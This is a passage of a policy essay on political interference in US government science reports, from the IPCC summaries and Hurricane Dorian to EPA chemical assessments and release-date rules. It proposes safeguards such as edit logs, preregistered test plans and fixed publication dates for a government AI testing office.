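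A dispute over measles deaths in September 2026 shows how easily a comparison of versions can fail. The CDC's public tracker had listed two deaths linked to an outbreak in Pennsylvania. According to Reuters' sources, Schwartz replaced the figure with an asterisk after Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. asked her to. The agency's internal system still showed two deaths, and *Inside Medicine* reported the mismatch. A day later, the internal figure was zero, according to *CDC removes two measles deaths from internal count* (Faust, 2026). CIDRAP's *CDC's new tracking method for measles deaths puzzles experts* notes that Pennsylvania had by then reported four deaths. A stricter definition of a measles death could justify a lower count. But people could see the change only because an employee had shared images of the internal system and a state kept its own count.

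### How governments edit the IPCC's summaries

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, lets governments edit only one part of its text, with the authors present.

Scientists write the chapters of an IPCC report and a draft summary for policymakers. Government delegates must then agree on every sentence of the summary, but they accept the chapters as a whole without rewriting them. Lead authors attend and can object to any wording that the chapters don't support. The sessions are closed to the press, but the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, a reporting service on UN environmental talks, publishes accounts of which countries objected to what.

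The 2014 report on cutting emissions is an example of political editing that readers could see. Governments removed figures from the summary that grouped countries' emissions by income, because some feared the grouping would affect their obligations in climate talks. They also cut most of the summary's section on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had led the chapter on that subject, complained in an open letter that they had deleted almost three-quarters of the section. But the chapter was left intact, so anyone could read what the governments had cut and judge the reason.

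This openness has drawbacks. Most politicians read only the summary, and a text that no government will veto tends to leave out whatever is most useful. The sessions are also slow. The one for the 2022 report on emissions was scheduled for two weeks and overran by a weekend. But a government that has approved a summary line by line can't easily disown it afterwards.

The IPCC was criticized in 1996 for changes made by a scientist rather than by governments. After governments had approved a summary in Madrid, Ben Santer, the lead author of one chapter, revised the chapter to take account of comments and match the agreed wording. The physicist Frederick Seitz wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that the authors had corrupted peer review. The IPCC replied that its rules allowed the changes, and its account is more convincing. Still, a public list of the changes with reasons would have answered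 Seitz much faster than the letters that followed.

CAISI could divide its reports in the same way. Commerce Department officials could negotiate the wording of a one-page summary with the testers, which might take an afternoon, but could not change the scores, methods and caveats in the body of the report. But CAISI's testers work for the officials they would be negotiating with, whereas most IPCC authors work for universities and research institutes that the delegates don't control.

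### Making edits visible

The simplest defense is a version log that records who changed which line and when. Software developers already use such systems, and AI testers know them well. In the drilling case, emails served as an accidental log, and the inspector general used them to place the edit between 11:38 p.m. and 2:13 a.m. But the department claimed that the emails were privileged, and FOIA lets agencies withhold most internal drafts for 25 years. An office outside the chain of clearance, such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, would therefore need to keep the log. Officials might respond by avoiding written records. Whitman and Connaughton settled disputes by telephone, and Cooney added "Please do not discuss by e-mail" when he forwarded the news that the EPA would drop its climate section.

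A log records what changed but not why, so officials who want a change should also have to give written reasons for it. Mahoney and Moss gave theirs in 2002, but Cooney could answer "no" because nothing required him to explain. Written reasons can also show that an objection isn't scientific. In March 2003 a White House budget official warned Cooney that the EPA's climate section, though "generally not new", would probably bring bad press, which isn't an objection to the science. Officials who knew that their reasons would become public would write more careful ones, but a scientist can at least answer a made-up scientific reason.

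Authors should approve the final summary, because that is where small changes do the most damage. If Black had sent the 2:13 a.m. version to the seven engineers, one of them would almost certainly have spotted the problem that morning. One stubborn author could hold up a report, however, so the rule needs a deadline of a day or two and a way for a dissenter to add a note.

An author who objects to the final text should be able to withdraw their name. The economist Richard Tol did so in 2014, when he asked the IPCC to take his name off a summary that he found too alarmist. His chapter stayed in the report, and the public learned that he disagreed. This option is less useful to a civil servant in a small office, where the boss can tell from a missing name who objected, and it is useless if the report doesn't name its authors.

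Finally, the office could publish the review comments. The climate program published outsiders' comments while Cooney was editing its drafts. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Written Public Comments on the Strategic Plan* (2003) prints the changes that groups such as the state climatologists wanted in the draft, under their names, but it doesn't show what the White House changed. The IPCC publishes comments from governments as well as experts, together with the authors' replies, and its 2021 report received about 78,000 comments. An AI assessment would receive far fewer, but some would contain a company's secrets, and reviewers may be less frank if they know that outsiders will read their comments. Publishing the comments a few weeks after the report, with secrets blacked out, would deal with most of these problems. Staff who see somebody evade these rules would need a way to complain.

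### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a government office tests a new AI model on 40 hacking tasks. The government considers a model dangerous if it solves at least half of them. With one attempt per task and basic tools, the model solves 14 (35%). With five attempts per task and better tools, it solves 26 (65%).

Suppose the testers' draft summary begins: "The model solved 65% of the tasks, above the 50% threshold. With a single attempt and basic tools it solved 35%." An official rewrites it: "The model solved 35% of the tasks, below the 50% threshold. Performance improved with repeated attempts and better tools." Both summaries are true, and every number in the report's tables stays the same. But a newspaper would call the model dangerous based on the first summary and safe based on the second.

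The official can reasonably argue that an ordinary user won't try five times with specialist tools, and the testers can reasonably reply that a criminal will. Readers can't settle the disagreement from the results, partly because the testers changed the tools and the number of attempts together. If each attempt had an independent 35% chance of success at every task, five attempts would solve 1 − 0.65⁵, or about 88% of the tasks, even without better tools. The model solved only 65%, so some tasks must be much harder for it than others, and a few may be beyond it.

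With only 40 tasks, each percentage is also uncertain. A common way to express this is the Wilson interval. For a share p of n tasks, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs between these two values:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This gives 22.1% to 50.5% for 14 out of 40 and 49.5% to 77.9% for 26 out of 40, which round to 22 to 50% and 50 to 78%. Both intervals barely contain the threshold, so the answer depends on what "reaching 50%" means.

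| Rule for reaching the threshold | One attempt, basic tools | Five attempts, better tools |
|---|---|---|
| The measured share is at least 50% | No (35%) | Yes (65%) |
| The top of the interval is at least 50% | Yes (50.5%) | Yes (77.9%) |
| The bottom of the interval is at least 50% | No (22.1%) | No (49.5%) |

A cautious government would choose the middle rule and treat the model as dangerous under either test, while one that wanted strong proof before acting would choose the last rule and treat it as dangerous under neither. The outcome also depends on the formula used to calculate the intervals. A simpler formula found in many textbooks, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives intervals of 20.2% to 49.8% for one attempt and 50.2% to 79.8% for five. With these intervals, the one-attempt result no longer reaches the threshold under the middle rule, and the five-attempt result does reach it under the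 last rule.

A test plan written before the first run would remove most of this freedom. It would name the main result, for example the share of tasks solved within five attempts with the better tools, and fix the rule, the formula and the wording for a result above or below the threshold. The testers would date the plan, deposit it outside the department and publish its hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters a single character. The office could then keep the tasks secret until the report comes out and still prove that the plan has not changed.

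Once the office publishes the plan with the report, readers can easily see that the plan names the five-attempt result as the main one, while the official's summary leads with the other result. A journalist could make the comparison in ten minutes, without having to prove a motive or find a leaker. The official could still insist on the change, but would have to do so publicly.

An official who wants a reassuring report could also slant the plan before testing starts, for instance by pressing for a single attempt with basic tools, so the log of changes has to cover the plan as well. Honest testers sometimes have to depart from a plan. If a bug in the tools made ten of the 40 tasks impossible, sticking to the plan would produce a meaningless number. The testers should then publish both the planned result and the corrected one, with the date they found the bug. CAISI already committed to its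 benchmarks before it saw the results for DeepSeek V4, so a fuller plan would extend something its staff know how to do. It would take perhaps a day or two of extra work before each test, which is a real burden for a small office with several models waiting.

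## Whether scientific integrity policies worked when tested

A version log or a test plan protects a report only if somebody acts when an official ignores it. Staff at US agencies who see this can usually complain under a scientific integrity policy, a set of written rules against interference with an agency's scientific work. Most science agencies have had such policies for more than a decade. The policies' hardest public test came in 2019 at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which, like NIST, is part of the Commerce Department.

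### The rules from 2009 to 2025

In a March 2009 memorandum, Barack Obama told agencies that political officials should not suppress or alter scientific findings, and that each agency should have a way to deal with cases where they did. In December 2010 the White House science office added guidance on releasing findings, using advisory committees, and letting government scientists publish. Agencies then wrote their own policies. The EPA released its policy in February 2012 and the health department followed a month later, but neither policy defined political interference.

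A week after taking office, Joe Biden issued the *Memorandum on Restoring Trust in Government Through Scientific Integrity and Evidence-Based Policymaking* (2021), which told agencies that political considerations should never distort scientific findings and required them to publish procedures for reporting and investigating violations and handling appeals. A federal framework finally defined political interference in January 2023. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted a definition that December, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the CDC did so in autumn 2024.

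The EPA released its new policy on 16 January 2025, four days before Donald Trump's second inauguration. The policy promised that the agency would "not suppress, unreasonably delay, or alter" findings for political reasons, according to E&E News' *EPA aims to safeguard scientists from political interference*. The 2012 policy had already forbidden staff to impede the timely release of findings, so the new one mostly sharpened an existing rule.

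On 23 May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14303. It restored the scientific integrity policies in force on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, until agencies could write new ones. The new policies must follow nine principles that the order calls Gold Standard Science, including reproducibility, openness about uncertainty and unbiased peer review.

In *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, the White House justifies the order by citing falling public confidence in scientists and most researchers' belief that science faces a reproducibility crisis. It also accuses the Biden administration of misusing science and gives three examples. The CDC accepted a teachers' union's edits to its guidance on reopening schools. The fisheries service based an opinion about right whales on a worst case that it thought "very likely" wrong, and an appeals court overturned the opinion. Agencies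 also relied on a climate scenario that assumed implausible amounts of coal burning.

Some of this is fair. If the CDC took the union's edits for reasons other than accuracy, that was political interference too. Several of the order's rules, such as the one requiring official statements about scientific work to match its results, would also help an honest tester.

Critics object mainly to how the order is enforced. Each agency head names a "senior appointee" to run the complaints process, which is the "sole and exclusive means" of dealing with violations unless a law requires otherwise. The appointee may consult scientists when designing the process but doesn't have to. The order defines scientific misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism and never mentions political interference. Falsification includes changing or omitting results so that the record misrepresents the research.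 That might cover an official who deleted a finding from a report, but it would be hard to apply to one who blocked the whole report. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Under President Trump's Direction, Scientific Protections Are Disappearing at Record Speed* (2025) warns that losing the newer policies exposes science to severe political interference.

The Washington Times (2025) cited a letter in which the House oversight committee, then under Republican control, said that changes to the EPA's policy would help unelected officials to "influence or stymie policy decisions". This objection is serious because appointees answer to an elected president and career scientists mostly do not. Its weight depends on how staff used the complaints system.

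### How a complaint moves through an agency

The EPA's procedure is the best documented. Under the 2012 policy, a staff member could complain to the agency's scientific integrity official or to a deputy in their own office. The official screened the complaint, gathered evidence and decided whether somebody had broken the policy. A panel from the agency's scientific integrity committee could decide complex cases and cases about senior officials. Neither the official nor the panel could punish anyone. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Further Efforts Needed to Uphold Scientific Integrity Policy at EPA* (2020) notes that the violator's supervisor decided whether to do so. If the violator were the head of the agency, that supervisor would be the president.

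| Step | EPA under its 2012 policy | Agencies under Executive Order 14303 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the complaint | The scientific integrity official or a deputy | A process run by a senior political appointee |
| Who decides | The official, or a panel of committee members | The same process |
| Who sets the penalty | The supervisor of the person at fault | Human resources officials, if the appointee forwards the case |

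From February 2012 to March 2020, the EPA's scientific integrity office received 85 complaints. It upheld 20, rejected 25 and was still examining 12. The other 28 were withdrawn, concerned other matters or went to the inspector general. The office had two or three full-time staff for an agency with 18,377 people on its email list. Upholding 20 complaints in eight years hardly stopped the elected government from governing.

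The office was most useful in small cases. One staff member complained that management was delaying a report that had been in preparation for several years. The scientific integrity official talked to the manager, and the report came out a week later. The inspector general criticized the EPA's account of this case because it did not say whether anyone had broken the policy, but few of the more famous cases led to publication so quickly.

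The EPA handled complaints about powerful officials less well. In one of two high-profile cases identified by its inspector general, the scientific integrity office had not assembled a panel by November 2019 because committee members did not want to judge senior officials or political appointees. The committee did rule on a 2017 complaint that Administrator Scott Pruitt had exaggerated the uncertainty of climate science in public statements. It cleared him because he had been giving an opinion rather than making a decision.

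That year, five employees and several members of Congress also complained that the EPA's press office had canceled talks by three scientists at a workshop on Narragansett Bay. Pruitt upheld the complaint in his reply to Congress that December and promised new procedures. The office in charge of the scientific integrity policy reported other upheld complaints at its next annual meeting but left this one out, so staff did not hear from it that a complaint against the agency's leadership could succeed.

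### Hurricane Dorian

The best-known test of a scientific integrity policy began in 2019, when President Trump claimed that Alabama was in the path of Hurricane Dorian as it approached the southeastern United States. Worried residents called the National Weather Service, and on 1 September its Birmingham office tweeted its forecast again, contradicting him. Trump then showed reporters a map on which someone had extended the storm's track into Alabama with a marker pen. The storm came ashore in North Carolina, but on 6 September the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the weather service's parent agency, issued an unsigned statement backing the president.

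Within five days, NOAA's scientific integrity officer had received four complaints, including one from the agency's acting chief scientist, Craig McLean. She asked the National Academy of Public Administration, an outside body, to investigate. Its panel reported in March 2020, and Stephen Volz, a career official who ran NOAA's satellite division, made the final decision that June.

Volz (2020), in *Final Decision on Allegations of Scientific Misconduct*, agreed with the panel that NOAA's acting head, Neil Jacobs, and its communications director, Julie Roberts, had violated the code of ethics in NOAA's scientific integrity policy. Under pressure from senior Commerce Department officials, they had issued a statement about the Birmingham forecasters' work that inappropriately criticized the forecasters, and they had not consulted the forecasters about it. The panel found that they had acted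 "intentionally, knowingly, or in reckless disregard" of the code. It rejected an allegation that NOAA had also broken the policy by telling forecasters to send media questions to its press office.

Volz made ten recommendations about training, guidelines and agreements between offices. He did not recommend discipline, and neither had the panel, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. AIP, a federation of physics societies, reported that McLean regretted the lack of recommended discipline.

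Jacobs (2022) rejected the findings in *Review of NAPA's Findings Regarding Scientific Integrity*, arguing that the policy was written for research and not for press statements. If every scientist had to approve every mention of their work, he wrote, the Birmingham forecasters would have needed the National Hurricane Center's permission for their own tweet. He also pointed out that the panel had found no "direct suppression or alteration of scientific findings", and that others had overruled his objection to the statement.

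Volz had an answer to the first point because the policy expressly covered press releases that refer to scientific work. Jacobs had a stronger argument about the standard of proof. The policy defined this kind of misconduct as intentionally getting around the scientific process, while the panel used a looser test from the accompanying handbook. His objection to the statement is a weaker defense than he suggests, because he and Roberts had twice recommended removing the reference to Birmingham and so knew what was wrong with the statement when they released it under NOAA's name.

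The bigger weakness was that the policy covered only NOAA's staff, while senior officials at the Commerce Department had drafted the statement. The panel did not interview those officials and could judge only the people inside NOAA who gave way to them. Lubchenco, Spinrad and Rosenberg (2022), who were among the complainants, praised the choice of an outside investigator but wrote that a lack of access to documents and key people had "severely limited" the inquiry. Volz urged the department to adopt a policy covering its own political leadership.

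In 2025 Trump nominated Jacobs to lead NOAA again. In late July, days before a Senate committee voted on the nomination, the agency put on leave the two officials who had led the Dorian inquiry, Volz and Jeff Dillen, a NOAA lawyer. Freedman's *Two senior NOAA officials were just placed on leave* quotes a NOAA spokesperson who said that Dillen's case concerned his recent performance and that Volz's was unrelated. Volz told Cusick (2025), in *NOAA satellite chief still doesn't know why he's on leave*, that he did not know why he was being investigated. The timing may be a coincidence, but other officials who have to judge a superior will surely notice it.

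The Senate confirmed Jacobs by 51 votes to 46, and he took over in October. At his hearing he said he would handle such a situation differently. Eos' *Sharpiegate Scientist Takes the Helm at NOAA* quotes Rick Spinrad, a former head of NOAA and one of the three complainants above, as "hopeful" that Jacobs had learned to fight within the political system. Jacobs is also widely respected as a meteorologist, so the case was not simply one of rewarding a bad scientist. But the policy did not prevent the statement, and it brought no penalty for the officials who broke it or for those who wrote the statement. Its main achievement was a thorough public record of how the statement came about.

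### A chemical assessment changed at the last minute

In a case at the EPA, a finding changed without anyone using the complaints system. The case also resembles an AI assessment more closely, because it depended on a technical choice that few outsiders would understand.

PFBS is an industrial chemical used in stain-resistant coatings, and it has turned up in drinking water. The EPA's research office spent more than two years working out a reference dose, the amount that people can take in without an appreciable risk of harm. The calculation starts from a dose in a study, usually of animals, and divides it by five uncertainty factors:

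reference dose = starting dose / (F₁ × F₂ × F₃ × F₄ × F₅)

Each factor is 1, 3 or 10, depending on how uncertain scientists are about, for example, how animals and people differ. A larger factor gives a lower, more cautious dose. The research office set the factor for missing studies at 10 for lifetime exposure and 3 for shorter exposure, partly because there were no studies of effects on the developing nervous system.

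The assessment had passed two outside peer reviews and was due out on 30 October 2020. Four days earlier, a political appointee in the EPA's chemicals office told the office's scientists to re-examine the uncertainty factors. The scientists had reviewed the draft twice without objecting to these factors, but they now proposed 3 and 1 instead, which would make the safe dose about three times as high. In December the agency's head agreed to publish both safe doses as a range. He reportedly called this a policy decision that needed no further peer review. The authors learned of the decision on 6 January 2021.

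The EPA published the altered version on 19 January, the day before Biden took office. The research office's scientists refused to put their names on it, so it listed no authors. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The EPA's January 2021 PFBS Toxicity Assessment* (2023) concluded that a company cleaning up pollution could have picked the higher dose to save money, though the Inspector General had no evidence that any company did. The new administration withdrew the document after three weeks, citing political interference, and published a revised one in April.

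The report was restored because the government changed, and the scientific integrity policy had little to do with it. Before publication, nobody filed a formal complaint or invited the scientific integrity official to the discussions. Managers in the research office thought the late review was political interference but did not tell the inspector general.

Afterwards the inspector general wanted rules on when staff could raise late scientific objections, and a requirement to tell authors promptly when officials changed their conclusions. The Biden administration's EPA rejected all five of the inspector general's recommendations, arguing that such rules would make interference look acceptable as long as officials were open about it. The inspector general replied that it had found no evidence of anyone coercing the chemicals office's scientists, and that they might simply have held a different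 view.

Both sides had a point. Giving prompt notice of a political decision does not make it a scientific one. But an agency also needs a way to tell an honest late objection from one made on orders, and the EPA did not have one. Requiring peer review of any late change to a result would have helped more than either side's position, because it would have delayed publication past the inauguration.

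### Why so few staff complain

The Government Accountability Office's *Scientific Integrity* (2022) reports that none of four health agencies, including the CDC, the FDA and NIH, could identify a formal internal complaint of political interference from 2010 through 2021. That period includes the months when appointees pressed the CDC to change its weekly report.

GAO interviewed 16 employees and opened a confidential hotline. People at the CDC, the FDA and NIH described incidents that they considered political interference but had not reported. Some feared retaliation, some didn't know how to report the incidents, and others assumed that their leaders already knew. GAO did not verify the incidents, and the group was too small to show how common they were. But the accounts show that a lack of complaints is poor evidence that no interference occurred. NIH officials said their procedures did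 not cover political interference because NIH had never experienced any, but one of the NIH employees described a possible case to GAO.

The agencies agreed to improve and wrote definitions and procedures. In January 2025, the health department launched an optional training course. According to GAO, 131 people at the CDC, 120 at the FDA, 175 at NIH and seven at the department's emergency preparedness office had taken it by March.

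The EPA's inspector general had found the same reluctance on a larger scale. It surveyed the whole agency in late 2018 and received 4,320 replies, a response rate of 23.5%. Of the respondents involved in science, 394 (14%) said they had experienced a possible violation of the policy and not reported it. The most common kind was interference by a manager or senior leader, which 251 people mentioned, and 175 mentioned suppression or delay. Another 207 had reported a violation, often to a supervisor, and 144 of them thought it had not been handled objectively.

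People with grievances may have been more likely to answer, so the 14% may not hold for the whole agency. But even if nobody else at the EPA had seen a violation, 394 people had seen one and not reported it. That is more than four times the number of complaints the agency's office received in eight years, though several of those people may have seen the same incident.

In an earlier EPA survey, from the last full year of the Obama administration, 72% of respondents said they could openly express scientific opinions about the agency's work without fear of retaliation. By 2018 the figure was 57%, though the comparison is rough. Awareness of the policy rose from 90% to 93% over the same period, so ignorance of the rules does not explain the growing fear. One respondent in 2018 described offices that "self-censor content they believe the current administration doesn't like". Another complained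 that some colleagues thought scientific integrity allowed only one legitimate policy choice, which is close to what the House oversight committee feared.

The EPA surveyed its scientists again in May 2021, and 2,668 answered. According to PEER's *EPA Scientific Integrity Survey Highlights* (2021), 56% disagreed that scientists had been protected from intimidation or coercion to alter findings. PEER represents environmental agency staff and campaigns on this issue, and its summary gives no response rate. In 2018, the Union of Concerned Scientists sent a broader survey to more than 63,000 scientists at 16 federal agencies, but only about 7% replied. Surveys like these can show that a problem exists in many places, but they can't measure how large it is.

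### The withdrawals of 2025

Most of the improvements that followed these findings did not last. NIH withdrew its 2024 policy in 2025. *EPA deletes Biden-era scientific integrity policy* (Bravender and Reilly, 2025) reported that in August the EPA removed the policy it had released in January. The EPA (2025) now lists its 2012 policy on its website instead, which bans suppression but does not define political interference. Under the order, a political appointee oversees complaints.

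In September 2026 the EPA published its second report on how it was carrying out the order. *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* covers August 2025 to January 2026 and lists 11 activities. Some are relevant to the quality of science, such as naming new peer review coordinators after a reorganization. Others have only a weak connection to it, such as a pilot project that uses satellite data and AI to track farming practices around the Chesapeake Bay.

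According to the report, the EPA follows the nine principles in all its scientific work, but is still developing measures of its compliance and a general training course for staff. The report doesn't give the number of complaints, violations or corrections, so readers can't tell whether anyone has complained under the order or how the senior appointee responded. The old system did require a public account of violations, though by December 2019 the EPA had still not published its report for the 2018 financial year.

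### Whether any policy covered the CAISI halt

Executive Order 14303 covers CAISI's staff because it applies to every federal employee who produces or communicates scientific information. NOAA's policy doesn't cover them because they work for NIST. Until the Commerce Department finishes its new rules, any NIST or Commerce policy from before 19 January 2021 also applies where it does not conflict with the order.

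As written, the order gives CAISI's testers a good argument against the June 2026 halt. It directs agency heads to publish, in a timely manner, the data, analyses and conclusions behind information that will clearly affect important public policies or private decisions. CAISI's reports seem to meet that description, since Senator Budd valued them for helping businesses avoid insecure models.

The argument would probably fail in practice. The duty to publish gives way to policies that protect national security and confidential business information. The order also lets the agency head decide, "in his or her sole and exclusive discretion", how far it applies to national security work. The commerce secretary could therefore declare CAISI's tests of hacking and biological weapons exempt, and nobody could overrule him. Even if he did not, the complaint would go to an appointee he had chosen. The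 order creates no right that a court could enforce.

In the Dorian case, Michael Kratsios, one of the two White House officials Budd addressed, heads the office that wrote the government-wide guidance on Gold Standard Science. If the instruction came from the White House, a complaint inside the Commerce Department could reach only the person at NIST who passed it on, and that person might have objected to it too.

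The EPA's short-lived 2025 wording would have suited the case better because it treated unreasonable delay as a violation in itself. But someone with a security clearance and no stake in the answer would still have to read the unpublished reports to determine whether the security reason was genuine.

### The Scientific Integrity Act

These policies all rest on presidential instructions, which the next president can replace. The Scientific Integrity Act would put the rules into law. Its sponsor, Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat, was among those who asked for the Dorian investigation. The House Science Committee approved a version in October 2019 with votes from both parties, but Congress has never passed it.

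The bill would bar federal officials, including political appointees who use or supervise science, from suppressing or altering findings, or from delaying them without scientific merit. Each science agency would have to adopt a policy, train its staff, set up a complaints procedure and appoint a career employee as its scientific integrity officer. The last requirement would have stopped the 2025 order from handing complaints to a political appointee. The bill would also have closed the gap that Volz identified in 2020 by requiring a policy for the Commerce Department's leadership.

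However, agencies would still judge their own leaders, which the existing policies handled worst. The EPA's committee members were reluctant to judge senior officials even when the rules allowed it. A career officer can also be put on leave, as Volz was. A rule for agencies would be hard to apply to a White House aide who gives an instruction by telephone.

For CAISI, the bill would need at least three additions. An outside body such as the Government Accountability Office should investigate complaints about appointees, with access to classified drafts and to officials in the department and the White House. It should have to report within weeks, since the Dorian case took nine months and an AI model may be obsolete by then. An agency head who decides not to discipline someone who broke the rules should have to explain why in public. These powers would let an unelected body question an elected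 government's officials, which is a real drawback, and they could be used to harass those officials. Limiting investigations to changes in findings and delays in releasing them, and excluding policy decisions, would reduce that risk. The EPA's record of 20 upheld complaints in eight years suggests that the caseload would be small.

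## Deciding when a report comes out and who can stop it

Investigators have a hard time finding out why a report was delayed when several officials simply failed to reply. In most US agencies, a report comes out only if everyone in the chain of clearance approves it, so officials can delay it by doing nothing. A rule that releases the report on a set date unless a named official stops it can avoid much of this difficulty.

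Requiring every reviewer's approval can delay many reports even when everyone is honest. Suppose a draft needs seven approvals, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of replying within a month, independently of the others. The chance that all seven reply in time is 0.9⁷, or about 48%, so more than half of the reports would be late although nobody objected to them. An official who wanted to suppress a report could also ignore it and appear merely slow. If silence counts as consent, every report without an objection comes out on time, and any report held back has a named objector and a stated reason. The drawback is that a reviewer who really is too busy loses the chance to catch a mistake.

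### The law on energy statistics

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistical office, probably has the strongest legal right to publish of any US agency of its kind. Under the U.S. Code's *Energy Information Administration* section, which dates from 1977, its administrator doesn't need approval from anyone else in the department to collect or analyze information. No other federal official has to approve "the substance of any statistical or forecasting technical reports" before the administrator publishes them.

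The right to publish without approval belongs to one person, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. The clause does not stop that person from asking for approval anyway or deciding not to publish. The Paperwork Reduction Act, which EIA acknowledges still applies to it, also gives the White House a say over the surveys EIA uses to collect its data.

In April 2025 the agency published its *Annual Energy Outlook* without the analysis that is normally its core. ProPublica reported that the agency had deleted the 53-page draft text at a late stage and published tables, charts and a seven-page note on methods. The Department of Energy said in its *DOE Statement on EIA Annual Energy Outlook* (2025), issued the same day, that the results reflected a "disastrous path" under Biden. The department was entitled to disagree in public. The agency then told staff privately that it was scrapping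 that year's international outlook. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) attributes that likely cancellation to staff losses.

None of this required anyone to refuse approval. An office that is free to publish may publish less because it has lost the staff who write its reports or because its leaders want to avoid conflict. Outsiders can't tell which reason explains the missing 53 pages.

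Tristan Abbey, who took over that September, was the agency's only political appointee, according to the BOE Report (2025), an oil and gas news site. The 2026 outlook did come out, and it projected that coal would mostly disappear from power generation if the government enforced its 2024 emissions limits, according to EIA's press release. Publishing that projection was only a mild test of the agency's independence, because an administration that likes coal could also use it to argue against the limits.

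A similar clause for CAISI would have let its director keep publishing in June 2026 without breaking any rule. It would need to cover both the content and the release date of test results, which are neither statistics nor forecasts. It would not stop the commerce secretary from dismissing the director afterwards.

### Fixed dates for official figures

Government statisticians also have rules about release dates, which grew out of a political dispute. In 1971 the Nixon administration drew wide criticism for the way it described unemployment figures. Congress began holding monthly hearings on the figures, and the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a directive on their release. Its modern version, Directive No. 3, dates from 1985 and covers 36 economic indicators, according to Brookings' *Principal Federal Economic Indicators (PFEIs)*. OMB gives agencies at most 22 working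 days after the end of a month or quarter to publish the figures for that period. Executive branch employees may not comment on the figures for 30 minutes after release, a wait that OMB (2024) cut from an hour.

OMB's *Statistical Policy Directive No. 4* (2008) applies similar rules to the other products of statistical agencies. The agency is solely responsible for the timing. Before each year begins, it must publish a schedule of its regular releases, and it must announce any changes promptly. It may share a report before release only once the report is final, and only under an embargo or in a secure room. If somebody breaks the embargo, the agency must publish at once, which leaves officials little reason to leak a favorable number.

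The agency also writes its own press release, which cannot include policy statements. Department officials may check the draft for these and put out a separate statement. Under this rule, Howard Lutnick's praise of American AI could not have appeared in the middle of CAISI's findings on DeepSeek.

A political appointee at OMB decides whether to grant exceptions to the rules on timing, schedules and early access. The directive also covers only some federal statistics. In 2008 two commenters asked OMB to extend it to the rest, whoever produced them, and OMB declined. The Department of Commerce has its own order on releases by its statistical agencies, but CAISI, which tests products, is not a statistical agency.

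The rules have worked well for the offices they cover. In August 2025 the jobs report came out on its scheduled day, and Trump dismissed the commissioner a few hours later. CAISI could not copy the yearly calendar, because nobody knows in January which models will come out in July. Its deadline would have to run from an event, such as a model's release or the completion of a test.

### The day after Thanksgiving

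The second half of the fourth National Climate Assessment shows why a rule should cover early releases as well as late ones. Its authors expected to present it at a scientific conference in Washington in December 2018. During Thanksgiving week, officials announced that it would come out that Friday, 23 November, two weeks early.

Defense One's *Why Publish a Dire Federal Climate Report on Black Friday?* (2018) quotes John Bruno, a coral biologist and report author who learned the release date a week ahead. The assessment's leaders had implied to him that someone else was dictating the timing. Another author, Katharine Hayhoe, heard on the Tuesday before the release and then went to submit final revisions. At a press conference, the officials in charge repeatedly declined to say who had chosen the day.

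According to Quartz's *Want to try to bury a critical climate report?*, officials said they released the report early because it was finished and they wanted it out before two climate conferences in December. That doesn't explain why they chose the Friday over the following Monday. The motive remains unproven, though few people who work with the press would pick that day by accident. Government Executive (2018) noted that the announcement was on NOAA's website but not on the Commerce Department's.

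If the aim was to bury the report, it failed. Quartz counted over three million results in a Google news search within a day, and several celebrities asked about the timing. The count is crude because it includes copies of the same story, but the odd date clearly became part of the news.

The White House then said that the assessment relied largely on the most extreme scenario. *Trump Administration Takes Aim at National Climate Assessment* (Thomas and Schwarber, 2018) explains that the assessment used both a high-emissions scenario and a moderate one. Readers could check this because the text was complete. The 1990 law and the finished, reviewed draft got the report out, but no rule protected its release date. Under the statisticians' directive, the program's managers would have chosen the date and been accountable for it.

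### A "public relations nightmare"

PFAS are long-lasting industrial chemicals found in non-stick pans and firefighting foam. Early in 2018 the Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry, a federal health agency, was preparing to publish a draft review of four of them. On 30 January James Herz, a political appointee at OMB, forwarded an email in which an unnamed White House aide warned of a "potential public relations nightmare". The aide expected "extremely painful" effects on the EPA and on the Defense Department, whose bases had polluted water supplies (email extract in Snider, 2018).

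Earlier in January, EPA career staff and appointees had also said they did not entirely agree with the health agency on the science (Halpern, *Bipartisan Outrage as EPA, White House Try to Cover Up Chemical Health*, 2018). Nancy Beck, an EPA appointee, responded to the aide's warning by recommending that OMB run an interagency review. Ryan Jackson, the EPA administrator's chief of staff, later told reporters that the agency was helping the government respond "in a uniform way" (WCBI, *W.H., EPA sought to block water pollution study*, 2018).

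A review might have been reasonable, but it had no deadline, and in the warning, the aide did not dispute the evidence. More than three months later, the health agency still had no publication date. No published email contains an order to stop the report, which is typical when officials can stop a report by leaving it in review.

The emails came out by luck, because the Union of Concerned Scientists had requested EPA records under FOIA about a different dispute and the PFAS messages were among them. Politico published the story on 14 May. Republicans and Democrats demanded the report, and Senator Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican from West Virginia, questioned the head of the EPA about it at a hearing.

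The health agency released the draft on 20 June, 141 days after Herz's email but only 37 days after Politico's story. The Hill's *Federal agency releases ‘public relations nightmare’ water contaminant study* puts the new safe levels in drinking water at about 7 parts per trillion for one chemical and 11 for another. The EPA's advice had been 70 for the two combined.

Halpern argues that scientists can't criticize a study they can't see. The Union of Concerned Scientists therefore wants the government to publish peer-reviewed documents on the day it sends them to OMB for review. Other agencies could then object to a report but not hold it back, though the public would sometimes see numbers that later changed.

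### The alcohol study

In April 2022 a committee of federal agencies approved a study of alcohol and health by outside scientists, partly to inform new dietary guidelines. The scientists published their method for comment, published a draft in January 2025, and submitted the final report in early March. The committee had planned to summarize the evidence for Congress that year, according to the website of SAMHSA, the health department's agency for mental health and addiction. Rabin reported in *Federal report on linking alcohol consumption with cancer withdrawn* that the scientists had learned by September that their final version would not go to Congress.

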